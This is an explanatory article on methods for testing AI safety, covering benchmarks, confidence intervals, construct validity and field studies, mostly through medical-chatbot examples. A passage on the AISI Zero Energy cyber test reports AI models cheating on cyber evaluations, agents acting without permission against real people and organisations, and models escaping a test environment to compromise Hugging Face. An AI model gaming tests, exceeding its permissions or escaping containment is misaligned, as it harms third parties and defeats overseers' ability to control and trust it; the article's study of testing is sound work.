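# Engineering and Social-Science Approaches to Testing AI Safety, and the Dispute over What the Tests Measure

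## What a safety test is, and three ways to approach it

AI safety testing means checking whether an artificial intelligence system is likely to cause harm. The companies that build these systems test them, as do universities, independent evaluators and, since 2023, government institutes. Many of the systems they test are large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers disagree about method. Some count a system's failures under controlled conditions. Others argue that a count means little until testers have defined what they are counting and shown that the test measures it. A third group studies the people who use the system, because a bad answer causes harm only if someone acts on it.

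### A chatbot that advises on medicines

A woman with a dental abscess notices her face swelling. She does not want to see a dentist, so she asks a chatbot which antibiotic to buy and how much to take. Someone testing the chatbot's safety could measure how often it fails on a fixed list of messages like hers. The tester could also ask what "harmful advice" means here, since a reply might name the usual antibiotic and then tell her to go to hospital. Or the tester could study whether people who use the chatbot come to harm.

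Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, counted failures. They prepared 500 conversations of three user messages each, and two physicians checked the scenarios. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication. The next two messages rephrase the request, for instance by asking what doctors usually prescribe or what to request at a pharmacy. Eight models received the same messages in the same order, which gave 4,000 conversations, and in 71.6% of them the model gave unsafe guidance at least once. The rate was 26.4% after the first message and 63.0% after the second, so a test that stopped at one message would have missed most of the unsafe conversations. Using the same messages also allows models to be compared. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, Grok 4.3 later gave unsafe guidance in 24.4% and Gemini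 2.5 Pro in 96.2%.

Those percentages depend on how "unsafe" is defined. Jamil and Schmitt class a reply as unsafe if it recommends or confirms a drug, gives a dose, proposes a workable substitute or helps the user get the medicine, even if it also includes a warning. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which tested five chatbots on painful nerve damage from diabetes, counted a reply as unsafe only if graders could identify how it could lead to a consequence such as a change in how patients treat themselves. By that definition, 28 of 300 replies were unsafe.

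The result of a safety test can depend more on how failure is defined than on which chatbot is tested. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports grades for 888 answers from four chatbots. Claude did best, with 5% of its answers rated unsafe, compared with 13% for the worst chatbot. But 21.6% of Claude's answers were "problematic", a broader category. Using that category instead roughly quadruples Claude's failure rate, a bigger difference than the less than threefold gap in unsafe answers between the best and worst chatbots.

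None of these counts shows anyone coming to harm. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a case in which someone did. A 60-year-old man consulted the chatbot before changing his diet and, three months later, went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had been taking sodium bromide, which he had bought online, and it had poisoned him. A single case can't establish a rate of harm, and he took the sodium bromide as a dietary change, not as a medicine.

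Estimating a rate requires a record of what people did with the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a tool for clinicians in African primary care, comes close to providing one. Evaluators judged 115 of the tool's responses, 7.8% of the total, potentially harmful. The clinicians appeared to follow the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, and they did not act on it in the other 48, so there were well fewer bad decisions than bad answers. These clinicians had medical training, though, and the woman with the abscess may have none.

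Each of the tester's questions has its own approach. In the engineering approach, testers count and grade a system's failures under controlled, repeatable conditions. In the measurement approach, they use social-science methods to define a concept, build a test for it and check that the test measures it. In the impact approach, they study what a system does to its users, to other people and to institutions. Many studies combine approaches. Jamil and Schmitt, for example, counted failures, but they also defined failure in writing and had two physicians label 400 conversations to check their automated grader.

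### The terms, applied to the example

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. TAF-MED and *RxSafeBench* (Argha, Alinejad-Rokny and Yang, 2025) are both benchmarks for medication safety. In RxSafeBench, the model reads about a simulated patient and picks the most suitable drug from several options. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, because naming the right drug earns credit on RxSafeBench but counts as a failure on TAF-MED when the user plans to go without a doctor.

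*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules. A red-teamer doesn't have to follow a fixed list of prompts. If the chatbot refuses to name an antibiotic, she might pose as a nurse or a novelist and adapt each message to the last reply. This method finds ways to make the system fail, but it gives little information about how often ordinary users come across them. Researchers use the term loosely. The study of 888 answers was presented as red teaming, even though it used 222 ordinary questions of the kind patients ask.

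In a *field test*, ordinary people use the system for realistic tasks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some could consult a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. A single programme can combine all these methods. For its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned model testing, red teaming and field testing of the same applications (*ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024).

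A *construct* is the attribute that testers want a test to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) gives the example of a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Testers cannot observe this tendency, so they infer it from the model's refusals of particular messages. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, contrast a construct with a criterion, which testers can measure directly. For example, the share of TAF-MED conversations with an unsafe reply is a criterion, while a chatbot's caution about dangerous self-treatment is a construct.

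*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Suppose a chatbot declines every message that contains the word "antibiotic", including a parent's question about how to store a child's prescribed syrup. It would do well on a test of refusals, but its score would reflect sensitivity to a word. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity also depends on the claim someone makes from the score. A TAF-MED result can support a statement about those 500 scenarios but fall far short of showing that a chatbot is ready for the public.

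*Reliability* is how consistent results are when someone repeats the test or another grader scores it. Safety is hard to grade consistently. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians rated answers that Nigerian health workers had written with and without a language model's help, and they agreed less about safety than about the other qualities. Agreement is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For safety, kappa was between 0.44 and 0.50. An automated grader using Jamil and Schmitt's written rules matched the physicians' settled labels 94.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.895. The comparison is rough, since the first figure measures agreement between people and the second measures a program's agreement with a settled answer, but detailed rules probably explain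 part of the gap. Reliability is not enough, because a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still leave out much of the construct, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

*Predictive validity* is how well a test result forecasts what happens outside the test. Working alone, the models in the study by Bean and colleagues named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Anyone who had relied on the models' solo scores would have expected far too much. (The models, GPT-4o among them, are now several generations old.)

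*Sociotechnical* describes whatever arises from the interaction of a technical system with people and institutions. The danger to the woman with the abscess is sociotechnical because it depends on what the chatbot writes, whether she believes it, how far away the nearest dentist is, and whether a pharmacy will sell her the drug without a prescription. Jamil and Schmitt cite a review of 162 studies from 52 countries, which estimated that community pharmacies dispensed antibiotics without a prescription in 63.4% of the encounters it covered.

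### Why safety is harder to test than skill

A chatbot that knows more pharmacology will score higher on a pharmacology exam, and hardly anyone would call that a worse result. But the same knowledge lets it give the woman a workable dose. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They argue that OpenAI's GPT-5 is better than the earlier GPT-2 at nearly everything, but one may still judge it worse on safety because it can help with things that GPT-2 could not do at all. A safety test therefore needs a judgement about what is bad, and how bad, as well as the description of performance that a skill test gives.

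The scoring rule already includes that judgement. In TAF-MED, a plain refusal counts as safe. NIST (2025), in the glossary to its ARIA pilot, counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations of an application's rules. For someone two days' travel from a clinic, a bare refusal may be more dangerous than an answer. Evidence about outcomes can inform the choice between these rules but can't settle it, because the choice depends on how much weight a tester gives to each kind of mistake. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, conclude that evaluation is never neutral, since someone must decide what to evaluate, how to measure it and what result is good enough.

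Safety differs from skill in degree. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) note in the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that scholars also dispute what mathematical reasoning is. Yu and colleagues accept that such skills are contested but regard them as bounded in a way that safety is not.

The harm an answer can do also depends on who is asking, unlike the correctness of a sum. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models and had another model grade each answer on a seven-point scale, once without and once with a profile of a hypothetical user. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the typical grade from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*,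 made the same comparison on real conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in four of the health conversations that looked safe in isolation looked unsafe once the grader knew what the user had revealed earlier.

Both results come from automated graders, and neither study tracked what happened to users afterward. A grader may mark more harshly after reading about a person's troubles. However, the grades in *Safe for Whom?* did not fall for low-vulnerability users, whose profiles the grader had also read.

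### Two claims under one label

People who speak of a "social-science approach" to testing AI often merge two claims. The first, about method, is that developers of AI tests should validate them the way social scientists validate theirs. Wallach and colleagues, who offer a four-level framework for getting from a concept to a score, argue for this because social scientists have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed things such as ideology and democracy. The second claim, about subject matter, is that testers should study what AI does to people and society. Weidinger and colleagues argue for this. They consider tests of a model's capabilities critical but insufficient, and would add studies of how people interact with the system and how it affects institutions, the economy and the environment.

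One can accept either claim and reject the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the validation methods of psychology to benchmarks of model abilities such as mathematical reasoning, which requires no study of users. Conversely, a health ministry would need hardly any theory of constructs to compare poisonings among people who do and do not consult chatbots, since doctors can diagnose a poisoning.

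Part of the confusion comes from how Wallach and colleagues answer the objection that AI evaluation is not social science. They argue that its concepts are bound up with people and society, so measuring them becomes a kind of social science. This argument works for "harmful advice" but less well for mathematical reasoning, where the simpler case for validation is that a score should mean what its readers take it to mean.

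The label "engineering" is just as imprecise, because Weidinger and colleagues took their wider view from system safety, a school of safety engineering that examines whole systems, including the people in them, instead of one component at a time.

### The government institutes

Governments took up this work in November 2023, when the UK and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan founded its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, describes all three as technical government bodies that focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. A bad result from one of them therefore does not by itself keep a system off the market.

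Some of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and in June of that year the American one, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten members, including all three countries, set up a network in November 2024 that is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), begins with the measurement approach. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the construct, and then ask whether the benchmark measures it. The guidance covers only automated tests and leaves red teaming and studies of human users to other documents.

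Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured, let alone of whether the measurement is valid. They list open questions about validity and about measurement in real-world settings under separate headings.

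## The engineering case: count failures under controlled conditions

In the engineering approach, testers control a test by holding everything fixed except the system, and then they count failures. A tester who has TAF-MED's 500 conversations can run them on a new chatbot and compare the results with those of the eight models that Jamil and Schmitt tested. Because the messages and the scoring rule are the same, easier questions cannot explain a lower failure rate. A developer can also run the same set every week to see whether an update has made the product worse.

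Counting failures in controlled tests can also give an answer before anyone is exposed to the system. A developer who runs a benchmark before release can still hold the product back, whereas a study of poisonings among chatbot users can't start until people are using the chatbots. Researchers are never allowed to test some dangers in the field. No ethics committee would let them send people with spreading dental infections to a chatbot to see who ends up in hospital, and the law forbids letting a model attack a real company's computers as a test.

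These tests are also usually cheap, because programs send most of the prompts and grade most of the answers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose.

### A simulated break-in

A test published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the approach at its best. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. AISI had planted a weak spot in its earlier ranges for models to find, but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the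 security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to learn whether a model could find and exploit a way in without human help.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in model usage and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before OpenAI released the model.

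Testers can score this test by checking the machines to see whether the model has taken over the network, without having to interpret a reply. Interpretation is less reliable because two physicians may disagree about whether a message on antibiotics is harmful. The difference between the models' results is also too large to be due to chance.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do, not what the public version will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Both make it harder to say how the model would fare against a real company. They matter less for comparing models, provided that all of them worked under the same conditions. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish, which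 makes a model look better than it is if it tends to get stuck.

Even 12 out of 12 leaves some doubt about the success rate. A model that broke in three times out of four would still succeed 12 times in a row about 3% of the time. A bigger limitation is that all 12 runs took place on one network. They show how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy, but are much weaker evidence of how many other hardened networks it could enter.

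The test was cheap to run but took five months to build, and the two newest models solved it on the first attempt. Testers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models all score so high that it can no longer rank them. This test can still separate the two Astra models by time and cost, but not by success rate.

A checkable outcome doesn't show how the model reached it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read the record of each run as well as its result. Controlled conditions can also fail. In a routine cyber test the same year, AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions another escape, in which OpenAI models got out of their test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. These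 failures weaken the argument that a laboratory can safely test for dangers too great to test in the field, because that argument depends on containment.

### From prompts to a percentage

Most safety tests send a model text and grade the text that comes back, without inspecting its network. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates leading models in partnership with their developers, published draft guidance on such tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and its main audience is technical staff at companies and at independent evaluators. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in December 2026. *Best Practice*, the International Network's guidance, builds on the draft.

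Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice about antibiotics to people who are avoiding a doctor. The tester first picks 20 topics, such as a dental abscess or a bladder infection, and writes ten prompts on each, for 200 in total. The International Network advises evaluators to read test items by hand, choose a varied set, and check that the items are not so easy or so hard that models all score alike. It also warns about contamination, because a model trained on the questions may score better than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk. NIST did so in the evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, which uses test data the models have not seen.

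The tester then chooses settings such as the instructions that precede each prompt, the number of turns in the conversation, and how much randomness to allow in the replies. Using the same settings for every model makes the results easier to compare. However, a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the International Network points out that a poor prompt shows little about what a model could do with a good one. A tester who wants to know the worst a model is capable of may therefore adjust the prompts to each model, and should record every change. The limit on computing power also matters, since AISI found that raising it changes an AI agent's measured capability. For the antibiotics test, the settings should resemble ordinary use, because the tester wants to know what patients will see.

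Next, testers grade the replies, often with a second language model. The International Network tells evaluators to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that testers who want to automate grading can end up measuring what a machine scores easily instead of what they meant to measure. When failures are rare, even a grader that usually agrees with people can give a misleading failure rate. If 5% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe, a grader that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones is right about almost 97% of replies. Yet the measured failure rate is 7.35% instead of 5%, and almost two in five of the flagged replies are safe.

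An average grade can hide how a chatbot fails. Imagine two chatbots that each fail 5% of the time on a test of 200 prompts. One always fails on the same ten prompts and never on the rest. The other has a 5% chance of failing each time someone sends it any of the prompts. If the tester sends each prompt ten times, the first chatbot fails at least once on 10 prompts and the second on about 80. A developer can find the ten prompts that the first chatbot fails on and fix its answers to them. The second chatbot's failures aren't confined to particular prompts, so a patient who keeps asking it questions has a fair chance of eventually getting a dangerous answer.

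### What the error bar covers

If the chatbot fails on 10 of the 200 prompts, its measured failure rate is 5%. A different 200 prompts would probably have given a somewhat different count, and testers calculate a 95% confidence interval to show roughly how different. The method would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. Here the interval runs from about 3% to 9%. If a rival chatbot fails on 16 prompts, or 8%, its interval is about 5% to 13%, and the tester cannot yet say which is safer. Comparing their results on each prompt would help, because differences in difficulty between prompts would largely cancel out.

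Before calculating an interval, a tester has to decide what the 5% estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider set of questions from which the benchmark is sampled. If the antibiotics chatbot always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the grading is correct, then its failure rate on these 200 prompts is exactly 5% and needs no error bar. The interval from 3% to 9% estimates the failure rate on all the other prompts the tester might have written.

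NIST shows that the choice between measuring benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. Two models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider set of questions, because the second comparison must also account for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers chose. The most common way to calculate confidence intervals, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times makes the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise.

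That calculation treats the questions as separate pieces of evidence, and the 200 antibiotics prompts are not. A chatbot that gives one person a dose for a dental abscess will probably give it to the next person who asks in other words. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

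Here m is the number of prompts per topic and ρ is the correlation between results within a topic. The correlation is 0 if results on the same topic are no more alike than results on different topics, and 1 if all prompts on a topic give the same result. With ten prompts per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 prompts then carry as much information as about 71 independent ones (200 ÷ 2.8), and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 13%.

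Writing more prompts on the same topics hardly helps. With 100 per topic, the tester would have 2,000 prompts, but the design effect would rise to 20.8 and the effective sample only to about 96. Two hundred topics with one prompt each would give an effective sample of 200 with a tenth of the prompts. A large benchmark made by rewording a few scenarios can therefore have an effective sample much smaller than its number of prompts. These intervals also assume that the topics are a fair sample of what patients ask about, and no formula can correct the error if the tester chose the first 20 that came to mind.

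AI 800-3 recommends considering a more elaborate tool, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form this gives every AI model an ability and every question a difficulty, and ties them to the chance p of a correct answer:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

NIST fitted models of this type to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The fitted models gave scores similar to the simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question, the distinction illustrated by the two antibiotics chatbots. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the language models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent when a question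 was repeated. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, their scores varied less from question to question, but their answers to the same question were less consistent.

The method should also work for safety tests, with answers scored as "safe" instead of "correct", and evaluators can add a level for topics. AISI offers a tool, HiBayES, for analysing results with several levels. But NIST's examples are all tests of skill, on which models make many mistakes. A safety test that produced only ten failures across 20 topics would provide very little evidence about which topics are dangerous.

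### Likelihood and severity

Engineers who work on aircraft or chemical plants define risk by both how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences would be, and they set targets for the probability of a dangerous failure. These targets can be far stricter than a typical benchmark could confirm. If a chatbot passes all 200 antibiotics prompts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 independent prompts with no failures.

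Yu and colleagues hold safety benchmarks to this standard, so they criticize them on engineering grounds. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, and two look for dangers that nobody had foreseen. For 166 of the 210 (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail proportion. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicating trends.

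The 81% is the least damaging of these figures, because testers have good reason to start with dangers they know about. But readers can easily mistake a good score for evidence that a system is safe in general, since only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out. The figures on severity are harder to defend. A pass/fail score treats a reply that recommends a slightly long course of antibiotics the same as one that recommends a fatal dose of a painkiller. Even where a benchmark grades harm from 1 to 5, it is often unclear whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2, so an average of the grades means little.

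On likelihood, Yu and colleagues object that testers present failure rates as probabilities of harm, although the mix of prompts in a benchmark has nothing to do with the mix that users send. They propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages that fall into the category. Suppose the antibiotics chatbot receives ten million messages a day and one in 1,000 asks for drugs without a doctor. If the 5% is the share of these requests that the chatbot should have refused but didn't, the calibrated frequency is 0.05 × 0.001, or five in 100,000 messages. At that rate, the chatbot gives 500 unsafe replies a day.

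Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four results do not follow from the formula. The version of the paper circulating in August 2026 still contained both errors.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the formula |
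|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The errors reverse the order of the two largest categories. In the printed figures, violence and extremism is almost ten times as frequent as sexual content, but by the formula, sexual content is about six times as frequent. A developer who relied on the paper would therefore start with the wrong category. The general point still holds after the correction, because categories with refusal rates between 0.8 and 0.98 still differ roughly 800-fold in frequency.

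Risk also depends on severity, which frequency doesn't measure. If one violent or extremist reply did more than six times as much harm as one sexual reply, violence would rank first. The formula also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, although many real messages about sex or violence are harmless, such as a request for help with a crime novel. The formula suits the risks of ordinary use better than those of deliberate attacks. Hardly any users ask a chatbot to break into a company's network, so weighting by prevalence would push the Zero Energy result close to zero, even though a single determined attacker could do great damage.

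To account for severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost the operator of a medium-sized platform. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests in HarmBench, a benchmark they criticize elsewhere for merging very different harms into one score. They assume that about 1% of messages are relevant attempts to get round the model's rules, that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, that the platform handles 3.6 million messages a year, and that damages average $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $13,600 a year, which they round to $10,000. They present this only as an estimate of scale, and say that a larger platform or heavier damages could raise it a hundredfold or more. Severity is harder to state for a failure such as a missed infection, which has no agreed monetary value.

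### Repairing the benchmark

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this, because the faults lie in how testers use benchmarks, and testers can correct them. Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for doing so and turn them into a 37-item checklist. They apply it to AIR 2024, which fully meets 7 items, partly meets 15 and misses 15. Some of the missing items would take little work to add. For example, AIR 2024 reports refusal rates without confidence intervals, which anyone with the data could calculate.

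*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, urges NIST to go further in the same direction. The researchers tested 14 models as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, and ran each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the agents became only slightly more consistent, more robust to rewording and better at predicting their own failures. Running each task once would not have shown this difference. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

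They also want testers to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, as well as the average. In their view, a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. They suggest setting thresholds for deploying AI as aviation does for aircraft, with stricter targets where a failure would have worse consequences. They add that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that a person supervises but far too low for one that acts alone.

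Repairing benchmarks makes them more expensive, which takes away some of their original appeal. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, although AISI has released a tool that saves money by continuing to test where results are uncertain and stopping where they have settled. Getting the necessary information is harder than paying for extra runs. A tester can calculate a confidence interval from the scores alone, but estimating prevalence requires records of what people ask, and companies hold most of those. Yu and colleagues rank continuing checks on prevalence among the most laborious items on their list.

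To show what a repaired benchmark might look like, Yu and colleagues built a trial version on the mental health of American teenagers. It bases the frequency of each problem on a national survey of young people and its severity on an existing clinical scale. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The burden estimate would help a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would learn more from the failure rate. Both figures rely on an automated grader, which matched an expert exactly on 77% of 30 sampled judgements and differed mostly where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning.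 With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

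## The measurement case: define the concept before testing for it

More runs and better error bars make a count of failures more precise, but they cannot show that testers counted the right thing. The measurement approach starts from that problem. Wallach and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement because many of the concepts being evaluated are abstract and contested. Testers can check directly whether a program has taken over a computer, but they cannot observe stereotyping or reasoning that way, and experts disagree about what either word means.

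Their proposed remedy is to write down what a term means before building a test for it. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that divides measurement into four levels.

### From a word to a number

The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a term. The *systematised concept* is a definition narrow enough to test, specifying what an observer would see and how those observations are combined. The *measurement instrument* is whatever testers use to apply the definition, such as instructions for graders, a classifier or a scoring rule. The *measurements* are the individual results, such as the grade for one reply.

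Wallach and colleagues illustrate the levels with text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult. To narrow it, a tester might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then look for patterns of language that researchers associate with demeaning speech, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The systematised concept is the number of times these patterns occur in a reply. The tester decides who will do the counting only at the next level. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, and members of the groups bring their own experience. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, probably cost least but may need more training.

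People who can't read code can challenge a definition if it is written separately from the test. A patients' group could object to a written definition of harmful advice, but would struggle to find that definition if it existed only in a grading program's code.

### One reply, two verdicts

Suppose the chatbot answers the woman with the abscess by naming the antibiotic dentists usually prescribe and the usual dose. It adds that the drug will not drain the abscess, that facial swelling can spread and block her airway, and that she should go to a hospital today.

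Whether this is harmful medical advice depends on how a tester narrows the background concept, which includes wrong facts, right facts given to the wrong person, missing warnings, false reassurance and much else. One tester might use a *supply definition*, like TAF-MED's, under which a reply is harmful if it gives someone who is avoiding medical care the means to treat a serious illness alone. Another might use an *outcome definition*, under which a reply is harmful if the person who receives it would probably fare worse than if they had spoken to a triage nurse, whose job is to judge how urgently patients need care.

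| Level | Supply definition | Outcome definition |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "harmful medical advice" | The same |
| Systematised concept | The reply gives a usable treatment to someone avoiding care | The person would probably fare worse after this reply than after speaking to a triage nurse |
| Instrument | Graders tick a list (drug, dose, substitute, way to get it), and one tick is enough | Two emergency physicians predict what she would do and how she would fare |
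| Measurement of this reply | Harmful | Not harmful, if the physicians expect her to go to hospital |

Each verdict correctly applies its own definition. If the chatbot had replied only that it could not help, both verdicts would be reversed, because a refusal provides no information and leaves a woman at home with a dangerous infection. A tester comparing a chatbot that informs and warns with one that always refuses would therefore pick a different winner under each definition.

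The four levels also help a tester decide what to do when graders disagree. Clearer instructions or more training may bring two graders together if they share a definition. If they don't, training can only hide the dispute by teaching both to follow one grader's definition.

Graders can apply the supply definition consistently, since a dose is either in the reply or not, but that doesn't make it the right definition. The outcome definition is closer to what people fear, but to apply it, physicians have to guess whether she will take the drug and ignore the advice about the hospital. If most people in her position would do that, the two definitions should lead to the same verdict on this reply. Finding out whether they would requires a study of what people do with such replies.

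The tester must also choose which conversations to grade. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use from attempts to make a system misbehave, and a sample of conversations of one kind doesn't support conclusions about the other. They add that testers can't simply replay messages that people sent to an older system, because what a user writes depends on the system's last reply. TAF-MED's fixed follow-ups may therefore include messages that no real user would have sent at that point.

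### Skipping a level

Wallach and colleagues argue that testers in machine learning often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, were built with only a broad definition of a stereotype. It was unclear, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding, and they may not have agreed with each other.

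Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have the same problem. Testers must decide how long a copied passage has to be to count, and a threshold of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) can give a different result from a threshold of 50. This choice may matter in a copyright dispute, but a reader who sees only the final percentage will not know about it.

*EvalSafetyGap* describes a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, published between 2018 and 2024. Many used contested or unclear definitions. For 27% of the benchmarks, the makers chose at least some of the material because it was convenient.

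Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of scoring method affects benchmark results. They took five safety benchmarks whose lists of harms all derive from the usage policies of major AI companies and collected replies from 13 open models. They then ran each benchmark's scorer (a grading model with its instructions and threshold) on the replies to every benchmark's prompts. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer graded 97% of the replies to its own prompts unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer graded about 45% of those same replies unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%.

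Not all of that range comes from definitions. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses a small, older grading model and treats almost any answer as unsafe, so it may be a poor grader. But the scorers from StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all use GPT-4o-mini as the grading model, and their results still ranged from 29% to 45%. That gap must come from their instructions and thresholds.

### Evidence that a test measures its concept

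A clear definition can still be a bad one, and an instrument can fail to match its definition. Nobody knows the true harmfulness of a reply, so the grades can't be checked against it. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several kinds of evidence. The weakest is *face validity*, which means only that the test looks reasonable.

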